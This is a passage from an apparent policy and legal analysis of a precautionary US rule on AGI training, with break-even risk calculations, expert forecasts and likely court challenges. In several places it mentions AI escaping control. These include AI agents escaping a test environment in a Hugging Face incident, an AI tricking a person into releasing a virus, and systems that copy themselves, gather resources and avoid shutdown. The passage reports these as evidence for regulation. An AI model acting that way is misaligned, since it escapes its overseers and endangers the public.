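Suppose an authority had guessed 1 in 10 for the first factor and 1 in 100 for each of the others, giving a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. If the incidents convinced it that escape was practically certain, the combined probability would rise to 1 in 10,000. That is a large increase, but the authority would still be guessing at the other two factors.

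The last factor is particularly controversial. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter AI could trick a human into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks that an attempt to make such a virus would probably fail in the laboratory, because doing one step out of order ruins the whole process. According to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*, Anthropic identified several cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which users sought help from its Claude models with work relevant to biological weapons, though the company could not prove that the users planned an attack.

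The lack of a catastrophe so far is equally weak evidence of safety. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n years, its yearly probability could still be as high as 3/n. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from experience alone would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

### A break-even calculation

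An authority that cannot estimate the risk can still calculate how far its rule would have to reduce it. Suppose the rule forbids companies to train AI systems above a certain level of capability without the authority's approval. All the inputs are assumptions:

- The rule costs $50 billion a year.
- The catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in the United States.
- Each life is worth $13 million, close to the figure the Department of Transportation uses.
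- People abroad and future generations count for nothing.

340 million × $13 million ≈ $4.4 quadrillion

$50 billion ÷ $4.4 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 88,000

The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 88,000. Each American would then pay about $147 a year to reduce their own yearly risk of death by that amount. Over 45 years the reduction adds up to roughly 1 in 2,000 per person, which lies between the two benchmarks in the Benzene case. If the rule removed only half the risk, the risk would have to be twice as high for the rule to break even, about 1 in 1,000 over 45 years.

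The answer changes sharply if the catastrophe is smaller or if the rule also delays useful technology. The last column adds a cost of $500 billion a year for the benefits people would lose if more capable AI were delayed.

| Americans killed | Yearly reduction needed at $50 billion | Yearly reduction needed at $550 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 34 million | 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 800 |
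| 1 million | 1 in 260 | 1 in 24 |

The $500 billion figure is no more certain than the other inputs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that American chatbot users would want about $5,400 on average to give up AI for a year. At that price, a year's access for 93 million people is worth $500 billion. A rule on future systems would not take away the chatbots people already have, so the loss might be much smaller at first. But if progress is rapid, experts expect the value per user to reach $18,000 a year by 2030, when a year's access for only 28 million users would be worth $500 billion.

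Some benefits of the rule would offset part of its cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. A rule that somehow prevented all of the additional losses would save $24 billion a year, nearly half its assumed compliance cost, and lower the first threshold to about 1 in 170,000. But such a rule would also slow AI a great deal, so the forgone benefits would be large.

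### Thresholds compared with forecasts

The forecasting panel's figures for 2030 allow a rough check of whether a rule could meet these thresholds. The check assumes that the catastrophe would kill exactly a tenth of Americans and that the risk is spread evenly over the four and a half years after the survey.

| AI progress | Yearly risk | Share the rule must remove at $50 billion | Share the rule must remove at $550 billion |
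|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1 in 450 | 5% | 56% |
| Slow | 1 in 5,600 | 64% | Seven times the total |

If AI progress is rapid, a moderately effective rule easily covers its compliance cost, and a very effective one could cover the forgone benefits too. If progress is slow, the rule has to be very effective just to cover its compliance cost, and it cannot cover both. The second comparison is probably too harsh on the rule, because the rule delays fewer benefits when progress is slow. Still, the case for the rule depends heavily on how fast AI improves, which is easier to observe than the chance of a catastrophe.

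The Delphi study gives a less stable result. The experts' imagined safeguards cut the five-year risk from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, or 2 points a year. If the catastrophe is a million American deaths, the reduction is worth $260 billion a year, five times the rule's compliance cost. If it is a $100 billion financial loss, the reduction is worth $2 billion a year, far less than the compliance cost, and the rule fails the cost-benefit test.

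### Whether huge stakes justify anything

Critics of such calculations argue that they can justify almost any rule if the disaster is large enough. The example supports them if taken literally. A rule that cost the entire output of the US economy, roughly $30 trillion a year, would break even if it cut the yearly chance of losing everyone by about 1 in 150. But each American would pay about $88,000 a year, which most people do not have. The value of a statistical life is a price for small risks, so it can reasonably be applied to a cost of $147 per person a year, and perhaps to the roughly $1,600 that includes forgone benefits, but not to a person's whole income.

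Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, recommended a similar break-even calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), so that people could argue about whether the required probability was realistic. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure that is less than a seventh of the loss assumed here for Americans alone. With Posner's figure, the $50 billion rule would have to cut the yearly risk by 1 in 12,000 to break even.

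The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed why the choice of a maximum loss matters. If each disaster ten times worse than the last is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit as worse disasters are included. In Weitzman's climate model, sufficiently deep uncertainty about extreme outcomes had a similar effect, and the result depended on where the analyst capped the loss. William Nordhaus (2011) replied that this holds only under special assumptions about risk aversion and the likelihood of extreme outcomes. The AGI example caps the loss at 340 million lives, so the total is finite but depends largely on that cap.

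A country also faces more than one possible catastrophe. Regulating a hundred different dangers at $50 billion a year each would cost $5 trillion a year, even if each rule passed a cost-benefit test on its own. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) argue that governments should not evaluate catastrophes one at a time, because paying to avert one leaves people with less to spend on the next. An AGI authority that considers only the danger from AGI could easily miss this.

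Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley defend spending to prevent catastrophes without relying on the enormous value of future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they estimate that spending less than $400 billion over a decade on several dangers, including AI, would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 340 million Americans, that would save at least 340,000 lives in expectation at no more than about $1.2 million each, which is low by ordinary regulatory standards. The 0.1-point estimate is the weak part because, like every other estimate of this kind, it rests on judgment. But the argument shows that an authority can justify substantial spending without adopting an unusual moral theory.

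In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Cass Sunstein accepts that governments may sometimes choose the option with the least bad worst case if they cannot assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic and avoiding it does not cost too much. He has long criticized broader versions of the precautionary principle because precautions create dangers of their own. A ban on AGI, for example, might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also leave a hostile government with the only AGI. If both outcomes are catastrophic, comparing worst cases does not settle whether to ban AGI.

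### Development abroad

The most practical objection to the rule in the example is that it might not reduce the risk. Companies could train the same systems in another country, and an AI catastrophe there could still kill Americans. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, American companies account for 80 percent of it, the rule would remove half of their share, and 90 percent of what it removed would reappear abroad:

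1/1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 in 25,000

The rule would still meet the 1 in 88,000 threshold, but not the 1 in 8,000 threshold that includes forgone benefits. If foreign developers were less careful than American ones, the rule could even increase the risk.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race but concedes that this would take coordination among all relevant companies and governments. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disagrees with companies that treat the race purely as a coordination problem and says they could stop on their own. He may be right about the leading companies, since a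 rival loses a source of ideas and pressure when the leader stops. But an authority would need evidence on how quickly others could catch up, and its calculation should include an explicit estimate of how much development would move elsewhere.

### Deaths from delay

Postponing AGI would also postpone any medical advances it brought. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. If a rule actually caused 1.15 million extra deaths a year worldwide, it would have to cut the yearly chance of human extinction by about 1 in 7,200 to save as many lives as were lost.

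This probably overstates the harm from delay. A rule might postpone a treatment by a few years instead of keeping the world on the slow path until 2050. Many of the forecasters also doubted that new AI treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing medicine from patients. But an authority that counts the lives a rule would save from catastrophe must also count the deaths caused by delay. Most of those deaths would occur outside the United States, and the earlier calculation counted only American lives.

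The economist Charles Jones compared growth with extinction directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. People should keep using it as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

The left side is 10. Jones starts the right side at 6, since Americans value a year of life at roughly six times what they consume in it. The right side rises as people grow richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, the right side takes 40 years to reach 10, and people accept a total extinction risk of about 33 percent. Under another common assumption, extra consumption loses value faster, so the right side reaches 10 in about four and a half years, and people accept a total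 risk of about 4 percent.

Economists have no decisive way to choose between the two assumptions, so even a reader who agreed with Jones about every fact could reach very different conclusions. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces ordinary mortality, because the gains and losses are then both measured in lives. In a 2025 paper, he concluded that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on safety could be justified without counting future generations. That is about $300 billion for the United States, six times the assumed compliance cost of the rule. His conclusion depends on the spending being effective.

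### Experts who disagree by a factor of about 170

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why experts disagree. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much toward the other.

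The disagreement does not always change the decision. If existential catastrophe means the death of all Americans and the risk is spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, the skeptics' figure is about 1 in 64,000 a year. To justify its cost, a $50 billion rule would have to remove 73 percent of the risk on the skeptics' figure, which is demanding but possible, and less than half a percent on the concerned group's figure. If the rule also cost $500 billion in forgone benefits, it would have to remove about 5 percent of the risk on the concerned group's figure but eight times the total risk on the skeptics' figure, which is impossible. An authority could therefore defend a cheap and effective rule to both groups, but an expensive one only to the concerned group.

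Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use such probabilities at all. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a risk. Forecasters cannot generalize from similar past events, because there are none. They have no established theory from which to calculate the risk, as astronomers do for asteroids. The third way is personal judgment, but a good record of forecasting elections or wars is weak evidence of skill at judging tiny probabilities. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable.

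These criticisms are persuasive against treating 10 percent as a measurement, but less so against break-even analysis, which does not require an authority to believe any particular estimate. Declining to act also relies on a judgment about the risk, namely that it is below the threshold. But if nobody can say even roughly whether the risk is above 1 in 8,000, the calculation mainly shows how much the authority does not know.

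### Acting before the evidence arrives

In 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding a high standard of proof before regulating can become a reason never to act. They pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research to delay regulation, and that AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems. They proposed that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, document risks and report incidents.

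Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy that year in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*. They also wanted governments to help produce the evidence by encouraging testing before release, requiring more transparency and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. The two groups therefore largely agree about reporting and testing, but differ more over how much proof a government needs before restricting a technology. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may adopt useless rules, while one that waits may act too late.

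The Hugging Face attack supports Casper and his colleagues on one point. The outside investigators could examine the agents' messages because OpenAI invited them in, and a less open company might not have.

Waiting may also settle less than its supporters hope. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers reporting an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. An authority would learn more from narrower tests, such as whether a particular model helps a novice make a virus, because testers can run those before anyone is hurt.

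## Would courts strike down a precautionary AGI restriction?

Suppose Congress creates an AGI authority, which issues a rule requiring its approval before anyone starts a training run that uses more than 10²⁷ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The authority explains that people might lose control of an AI system trained on that scale, leaving them unable to correct it or shut it down, and that nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is. A developer whose next model would exceed the limit sues.

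No federal court has reviewed a precautionary AGI restriction. The best guides are the cases on other precautionary rules and two 2026 rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The outcome would depend heavily on what Congress had written, so it helps to consider the restriction under three different statutes.

### Three possible statutes

| What the statute allows | Finding the authority needs | Who has the burden | Likeliest ground of defeat |
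|---|---|---|---|
| Rules "reasonably necessary" to prevent a significant or unreasonable risk | Unrestricted training above the limit poses such a risk, and the rule would reduce it | The authority must support the finding with evidence | The authority never found that the risk was significant |
| "Appropriate" measures against dangers from AI | The rule is worth its disadvantages, including its cost | The authority must give reasons, and the developer must show that they are unreasonable | The authority ignored cost or another important factor |
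| Training only under a license, for which the developer must show safety | The developer has not shown that its system would be safe | The developer must prove safety | The authority's standard of proof was unclear, or changed |

Under the first statute, a judge who followed Stevens's opinion in the Benzene case would require evidence that the risk of losing control is probably significant. A mere possibility is not enough, although the catastrophe itself need not be probable.

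The authority could try to meet Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example with forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if AI progress is slow. If it killed exactly a tenth and everyone were equally exposed, each person's risk would be

1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000

With rapid progress, the expert's estimate is 5 percent and each person's risk is 1 in 200. The skeptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent. Even that estimate implies a risk of about 1 in 1,400 per person over a 45-year working life, if the catastrophe kills everyone.

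These figures make the risk look significant by the standards of workplace safety, but they are opinions. They also cover catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI, while the rule is meant to prevent loss of control. Powell, whose vote OSHA needed, would have accepted the weight of expert opinion if no known method could produce a reasonable estimate, but a judge who took the plurality's burden of proof literally might not accept it.

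The statute's choice between "unreasonable" and "significant" risk also matters. Whether a risk is "unreasonable" depends partly on the burden on developers, and after *East Fork* the Fifth Circuit would probably ask why a milder rule would fail. "Significant" concerns only the size of the risk, but a court could still ask about milder rules if the statute also says "reasonably necessary."

The second statute is easier for the authority because "appropriate" sets no minimum level of risk. The developer would have to show that the rule was arbitrary, and after *Michigan* it would first look for a cost that the authority had ignored. The authority would have to explain why preventing an unmeasured danger was worth delaying useful technology. The vague word gives the authority discretion, but it also lets the developer argue that Congress would have been more specific if it had meant to let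 officials halt the industry's largest projects.

The third statute resembles the law on new drugs. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA must refuse if the company's tests do not show that the drug is safe, and it does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. Under an AI license of this kind, uncertainty about loss of control would count against the developer.

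*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines approval systems for AI modeled on those for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Drug approval has separate stages, so under a similar system regulators could examine an AI system several times before its release. Aviation regulators approve a design first, then its manufacture. Nuclear regulators require features that prevent accidents, which for AI might mean isolating a system from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying it out of the building.

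A developer that was denied a license would probably complain that the authority had changed its standard. E-cigarette makers made this complaint under a similar law, which requires them to show that selling a new product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". They said the FDA had told them that long-term studies would probably be unnecessary, then rejected their applications partly for lacking them. The Fifth Circuit agreed, but in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance. An AGI authority that published its tests in advance and kept to them could rely on that decision.

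Unlike a drug company, which can test a small dose on a few volunteers before it sells anything, an AGI developer has no accepted test to show, before training begins, that a system more capable than any in existence will stay under human control. If the authority demanded that proof, the license would amount to a ban, and a judge might doubt that Congress had meant to enact one. It would help if the authority could approve part of a training run, have the partly trained system tested, and then decide whether the developer may continue. The Supreme Court allowed a similar approach in 1961, when it let the Atomic Energy Commission permit the construction of a reactor before finding that the finished plant would be safe to operate.

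### A thin record and a full one

The authority could support the same rule with two very different records. The first might contain little more than the statement that nobody can exclude loss of control. That is true, but it is also true at 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ operations, so a judge could not tell why the authority chose 10²⁷. On this record, the rule would very probably fail under the first two statutes. It might survive under the third, because Congress would already have required developers to get a license, and the authority could refuse one if the application did not resolve the question of control.

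In the second record, the authority reports the lowest and highest serious estimates of the risk and explains why it cannot dismiss either. It also breaks loss of control into steps and gives the evidence for each. That evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents took the first step by escaping from a test environment.

It then compares milder rules. In this invented example, each measure includes those above it.

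| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the risk removed | Extra cost per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | $0.2 billion | 5% | $40 million |
| Outside audits | $2 billion | 20% | $120 million |
| Approval in stages, with tests during training | $15 billion | 40% | $650 million |
| Full approval before training starts | $50 billion | 50% | $3.5 billion |

The right choice depends on how much a percentage point is worth. If the catastrophe would kill 34 million Americans, at $13 million each, the loss is $442 trillion. For the period up to 2030, the forecasting panel put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at 1 percent with rapid AI progress and 0.08 percent with slow progress. Spread over the four and a half years after the survey, the first figure is a yearly risk of about 1 in 450, so removing one percent of the risk is worth

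$442 trillion ÷ 450 × 1/100 ≈ $9.8 billion a year

On that estimate, even full approval is worth its extra cost. The 0.08 percent forecast for slow progress, spread over the same four and a half years, is a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,600. A percentage point is then worth about $790 million, so approval in stages is barely worthwhile and full approval is not. The authority could then explain that it chose full approval because it expects rapid progress, and say what evidence would persuade it to switch to stages. No court has required a calculation like this under a statute without the words "least burdensome". But it answers the question that EPA left open when it banned asbestos, and a judge can follow it without accepting any of the numbers as exact.

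The full record also includes estimates of how much training would move abroad and how well chip export controls would prevent this. Finally, it covers whether the limit still makes sense if it does not apply to everyone, a question EPA did not answer in *Ohio*. Suppose two developers each create a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and the rule halves it for both. The total falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If a court exempts one of them, the total is 1.5 in 1,000, so the rule still achieves half the reduction. But the exempt developer might hire its rival's engineers, win its customers and train larger systems. If that raised its own risk by half, the total would return to 2 in 1,000, the same as without the rule.

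EPA could have argued in *Ohio* that cleaning up one factory helps regardless of what happens at the others. An AGI authority could not rely on that argument alone, because holding back one developer may encourage another. The authority should explain why it expects this effect to be small, or require a new review of the limit if a large developer or country falls outside the rule.

With the full record, the rule would probably survive ordinary review under the second statute and very probably under the third. The case would be closer under the first, since a court could still object that the record contained many opinions about the risk but no measurement of it.

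### Whether Congress gave the authority enough power

A developer could accept the full record and still argue that the authority had no power to issue the rule. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an EPA plan to shift electricity production from coal toward gas, wind and solar power. The Clean Air Act let EPA require the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court held that this phrase did not clearly authorize that shift.

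Mark and Scher have no doubt that a federal approval system for AI would raise a major question. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and no existing agency has specific authority over what AI systems can do. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) also argues that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

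The Court returned to the doctrine on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, holding that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, according to Mondaq's *Major Questions, Major Drama*. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute, and Justice Kagan wrote for them that the doctrine was unnecessary. She has also accused the Court of using it to cancel broad powers that Congress had granted. The article still advises challengers to raise the doctrine, because most of the justices have shown they will apply it in some cases.

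The authority would have a stronger case under any of the three hypothetical statutes than the government had in those two cases, because Congress would have written the statute for AI, whereas EPA and the president had found sweeping powers in older laws. A developer's argument under the doctrine would be weakest against the licensing statute, since Congress itself would have prohibited unapproved training. It would be strongest against the statute on "appropriate" measures if Congress had not said whether those measures included stopping a training run. The developer would then argue that the authority had been created to set safety standards and had put itself in charge of the industry.

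The government could answer a major questions challenge by arguing that the rule concerns national security. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Kavanaugh wrote separately that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. This argument is weaker since the tariff case, in which three justices applied the doctrine to a power over foreign trade.

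### Training as speech

A developer would probably also claim that the rule violates the First Amendment. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the amendment protects what AI systems produce, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because companies make editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to rules aimed at language models. The government would then have to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most restrictions fail that test.

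Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They expect courts to treat an approval requirement as a licensing system, which can be lawful if officials have limited discretion and applicants can get a prompt decision and prompt court review. If the system does not depend on the content of a model's output, it only has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial connection to an important public interest.

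A limit on computing applies to a poetry generator and a chemistry assistant alike, so on its face it does not depend on content. The approval process is more vulnerable, because a developer could call it censorship if the authority refused permission over a partly trained model's answers in a test. Mark and Scher answer that stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions resembles regulating conduct more than speech. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation without requiring proof that any attack was imminent. But they warn that loss of control "may prove too abstract for certain courts", whereas help with biological weapons is closer to the harm in *Holder*. An authority that expected a First Amendment challenge would therefore be safer citing both dangers, if its evidence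 supported both.

Milder rules do not avoid this problem entirely. A duty to report on training runs compels speech. According to commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the same disclosure rule can fare very differently depending on which test the judge applies. The authority should consider this when it compares reporting and audits with approval.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

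In 2026 two federal courts reviewed a national security measure against an AI developer and reached opposite results. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had insisted on "all lawful uses". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The designations kept Claude out of military systems and contractors' work for the military.

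On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) set aside one of the designations. The statute defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would do so. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo written one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic wrote the memo. Hegseth also had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He stated that they were not, but the record contained no discussion of any.

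Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but concluded that the designation failed "even according maximum deference" because the government could not explain why it suspected sabotage. An AGI authority with a thin record would face the same problem if its statute required a finding about the size of the risk.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. The court also accepted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, because reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time would have been slow, expensive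 and uncertain. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that "manipulate", next to words like "sabotage", meant hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose lawful terms it disliked.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference between the rulings. But the courts also disagreed about how much explanation to expect from the Pentagon when it says that no milder measure would work. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

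The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would help an AGI authority. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that it was enough for the judges that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. They did not ask how likely such a change was. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Katsas noted that the model was unpredictable. Unpredictability had not helped the government in California, because it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of this kind. Such a concession would do less harm to a rule that covered every developer above a limit, because the rule would not single anyone out. The authority would still have to explain why it exempted smaller models, which are also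 unpredictable.

The comparison has limits. Both cases concerned what the military buys, and even Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, whereas a limit on training would restrict how a company uses its own money and equipment. The deference also went to officials who wanted to use AI with fewer restrictions. If the Pentagon opposed a limit on training, the developer could quote the Pentagon in court. The D.C. Circuit decision also may not stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

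### Where and when the developer sues

The two courts had disagreed months earlier about suspending the designations. Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on April 8. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the refusal, in which the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during a war. The majority in *Ohio* had largely avoided comparing the harms on each side.

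An early stay would be especially damaging to a limit on training. Suppose a court suspended the rule for 18 months and then upheld it. By then the developer could have finished training the system. The authority might order the developer to delete it, but could not recover copies that someone had stolen or released. The authority could fairly argue that a stay would end the case in the developer's favor whatever the final judgment. The developer would reply that it could lose its lead over its rivals during an 18-month delay, and that no court could restore that lead. If the record showed only that loss of control is possible, the authority could not tell the judges how large the harm to the public might be. With the full record, it would have evidence of that harm for them to weigh against the developer's loss.

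The choice of court could matter as much. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic brought its two cases in different courts because one of the statutes sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit. If an AI statute named no court, a developer could look for one that reviews safety rules strictly. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025), the Supreme Court let retailers challenge the FDA's refusal to approve an e-cigarette. The manufacturer, based in North Carolina, had joined with retailers from Texas and Mississippi to sue in the Fifth Circuit. An AI developer in California might join with a customer in Texas to do the same.

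The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA lets a single court cancel a rule nationwide, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court decides it does not, the authority could end up with one of the two developers above exempt and the other still bound.

### Deference to predictions of danger

The authority's best argument on the merits is that judges should not overrule a reasonable prediction about a danger they cannot measure either. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The government feared that China would use the app to collect Americans' data for spying. It did not show that China had already done so, but the justices found the prediction reasonable and did not make Congress wait for proof. They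 assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, and none dissented. An opinion piece in The Nation (2025) called the decision "very good news" for the regulation of AI.

Relying on the TikTok decision to defend an AGI restriction is somewhat optimistic. In that case, Congress had made the prediction, and it concerned a foreign adversary with a history of collecting such data. An AGI authority would be an agency predicting an accident at an American company, and the APA would require it to explain its reasoning. The justices also stressed that they were being cautious because the technology was new, and that their analysis was narrow. The decision would help most if Congress had made its own findings about loss of control or had set the limit on training in the statute.

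The authority could also cite *Baltimore Gas*, in which the Supreme Court deferred to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* left that kind of deference largely intact. But the commission had years of experience with radiation and its effects. A new AGI authority would have no such experience and would be choosing among experts whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

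Still, judges do not have to decide which expert is right. If respected scientists hold each view, and the authority explains why it gave weight to the more worried ones, its decision looks like the choice between two respectable models that Stevens's concessions seem to allow. The developer's best reply is that respectable opinion supports some precaution, but not necessarily this restriction. The authority must therefore compare the restriction with audits and staged approval, even if the court defers to it completely about the danger.

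### What Congress could write

Congress could remove most of these doubts in advance. It could address the major questions doctrine by stating plainly that the authority may require approval before training begins. It would also have to decide who sets the computing limit. A number in the statute is hard to challenge but goes out of date. If the computing needed for the same result halves every eight months, then after two years a developer could stay within a fixed limit and train a system that would have needed eight times that much computing when the limit was set. Letting the authority adjust the number would allow the rule to keep up, but would also give the authority more discretion for developers to challenge.

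An explicit precautionary standard would change the outcome under the first statute. Congress could let the authority act on credible scientific evidence that a training run could contribute to mass deaths, "even if the probability cannot be estimated". A court could then no longer require proof of a significant risk. The Fifth Circuit said in *East Fork* that the chemicals law authorizes nothing like a precautionary principle, which suggests that Congress would have to write one into the statute. Such a standard would probably be constitutional. Mondaq's *Tax Law Increasingly Subject To Administrative And Constitutional Law* notes that the Supreme Court has upheld powers to restrict drugs temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety" and to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

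The objection to restricting AGI without estimating the risk is that the size of the risk separates a serious danger from a far-fetched one. Without an estimate, an official who dislikes a company could almost always find one credible scientist with a worrying scenario. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the authority to describe how the harm would happen, cite evidence for each step and answer the best contrary evidence. A court could review all of that without a probability estimate.

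Congress could also specify whether the authority must consider cost. If public safety were the only criterion, as in *Whitman*, a developer could not win by showing that the authority had ignored lost revenue. But the authority could then also ignore deaths from delayed medicines, unless the statute counted them as a matter of safety. Requiring it to consider cost would bring in those deaths, but would also give developers, who have most of the information about costs, more grounds to sue. As a compromise, the statute could require the authority to describe the main costs and explain why it accepts them, but state that it need not put a dollar value on the benefits or show that they exceed the costs.

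A reversed burden of proof would protect the public best when nobody knows how large the danger is, but it would also let the authority refuse a license by asking for evidence nobody can produce. Large developers with their own safety teams might be the only ones able to apply, so the license could protect them from competition. Published tests and a deadline for each decision would limit such abuse. Mark and Scher recommend that the law also specify exactly when a developer becomes entitled to approval, since a company with an entitlement can demand a fair procedure before losing it.

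Expiry dates are a more modest change. For example, the attorney general can restrict a drug temporarily without the usual full review, but the restriction ends after two years unless the government extends it for a third year or completes the procedure for a permanent one. A judge may accept weaker evidence for a rule that will soon lapse, and the authority has to re-examine the evidence before renewing it.

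An expiry date can weaken judicial review, because a lawsuit may take longer than the rule lasts. The authority could issue a series of short rules, each of which expires before a court reaches a final judgment. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway because the dispute is likely to recur. Congress could require a new record or its own vote before a second renewal, but a restriction might then lapse because Congress was deadlocked when the danger was greatest.

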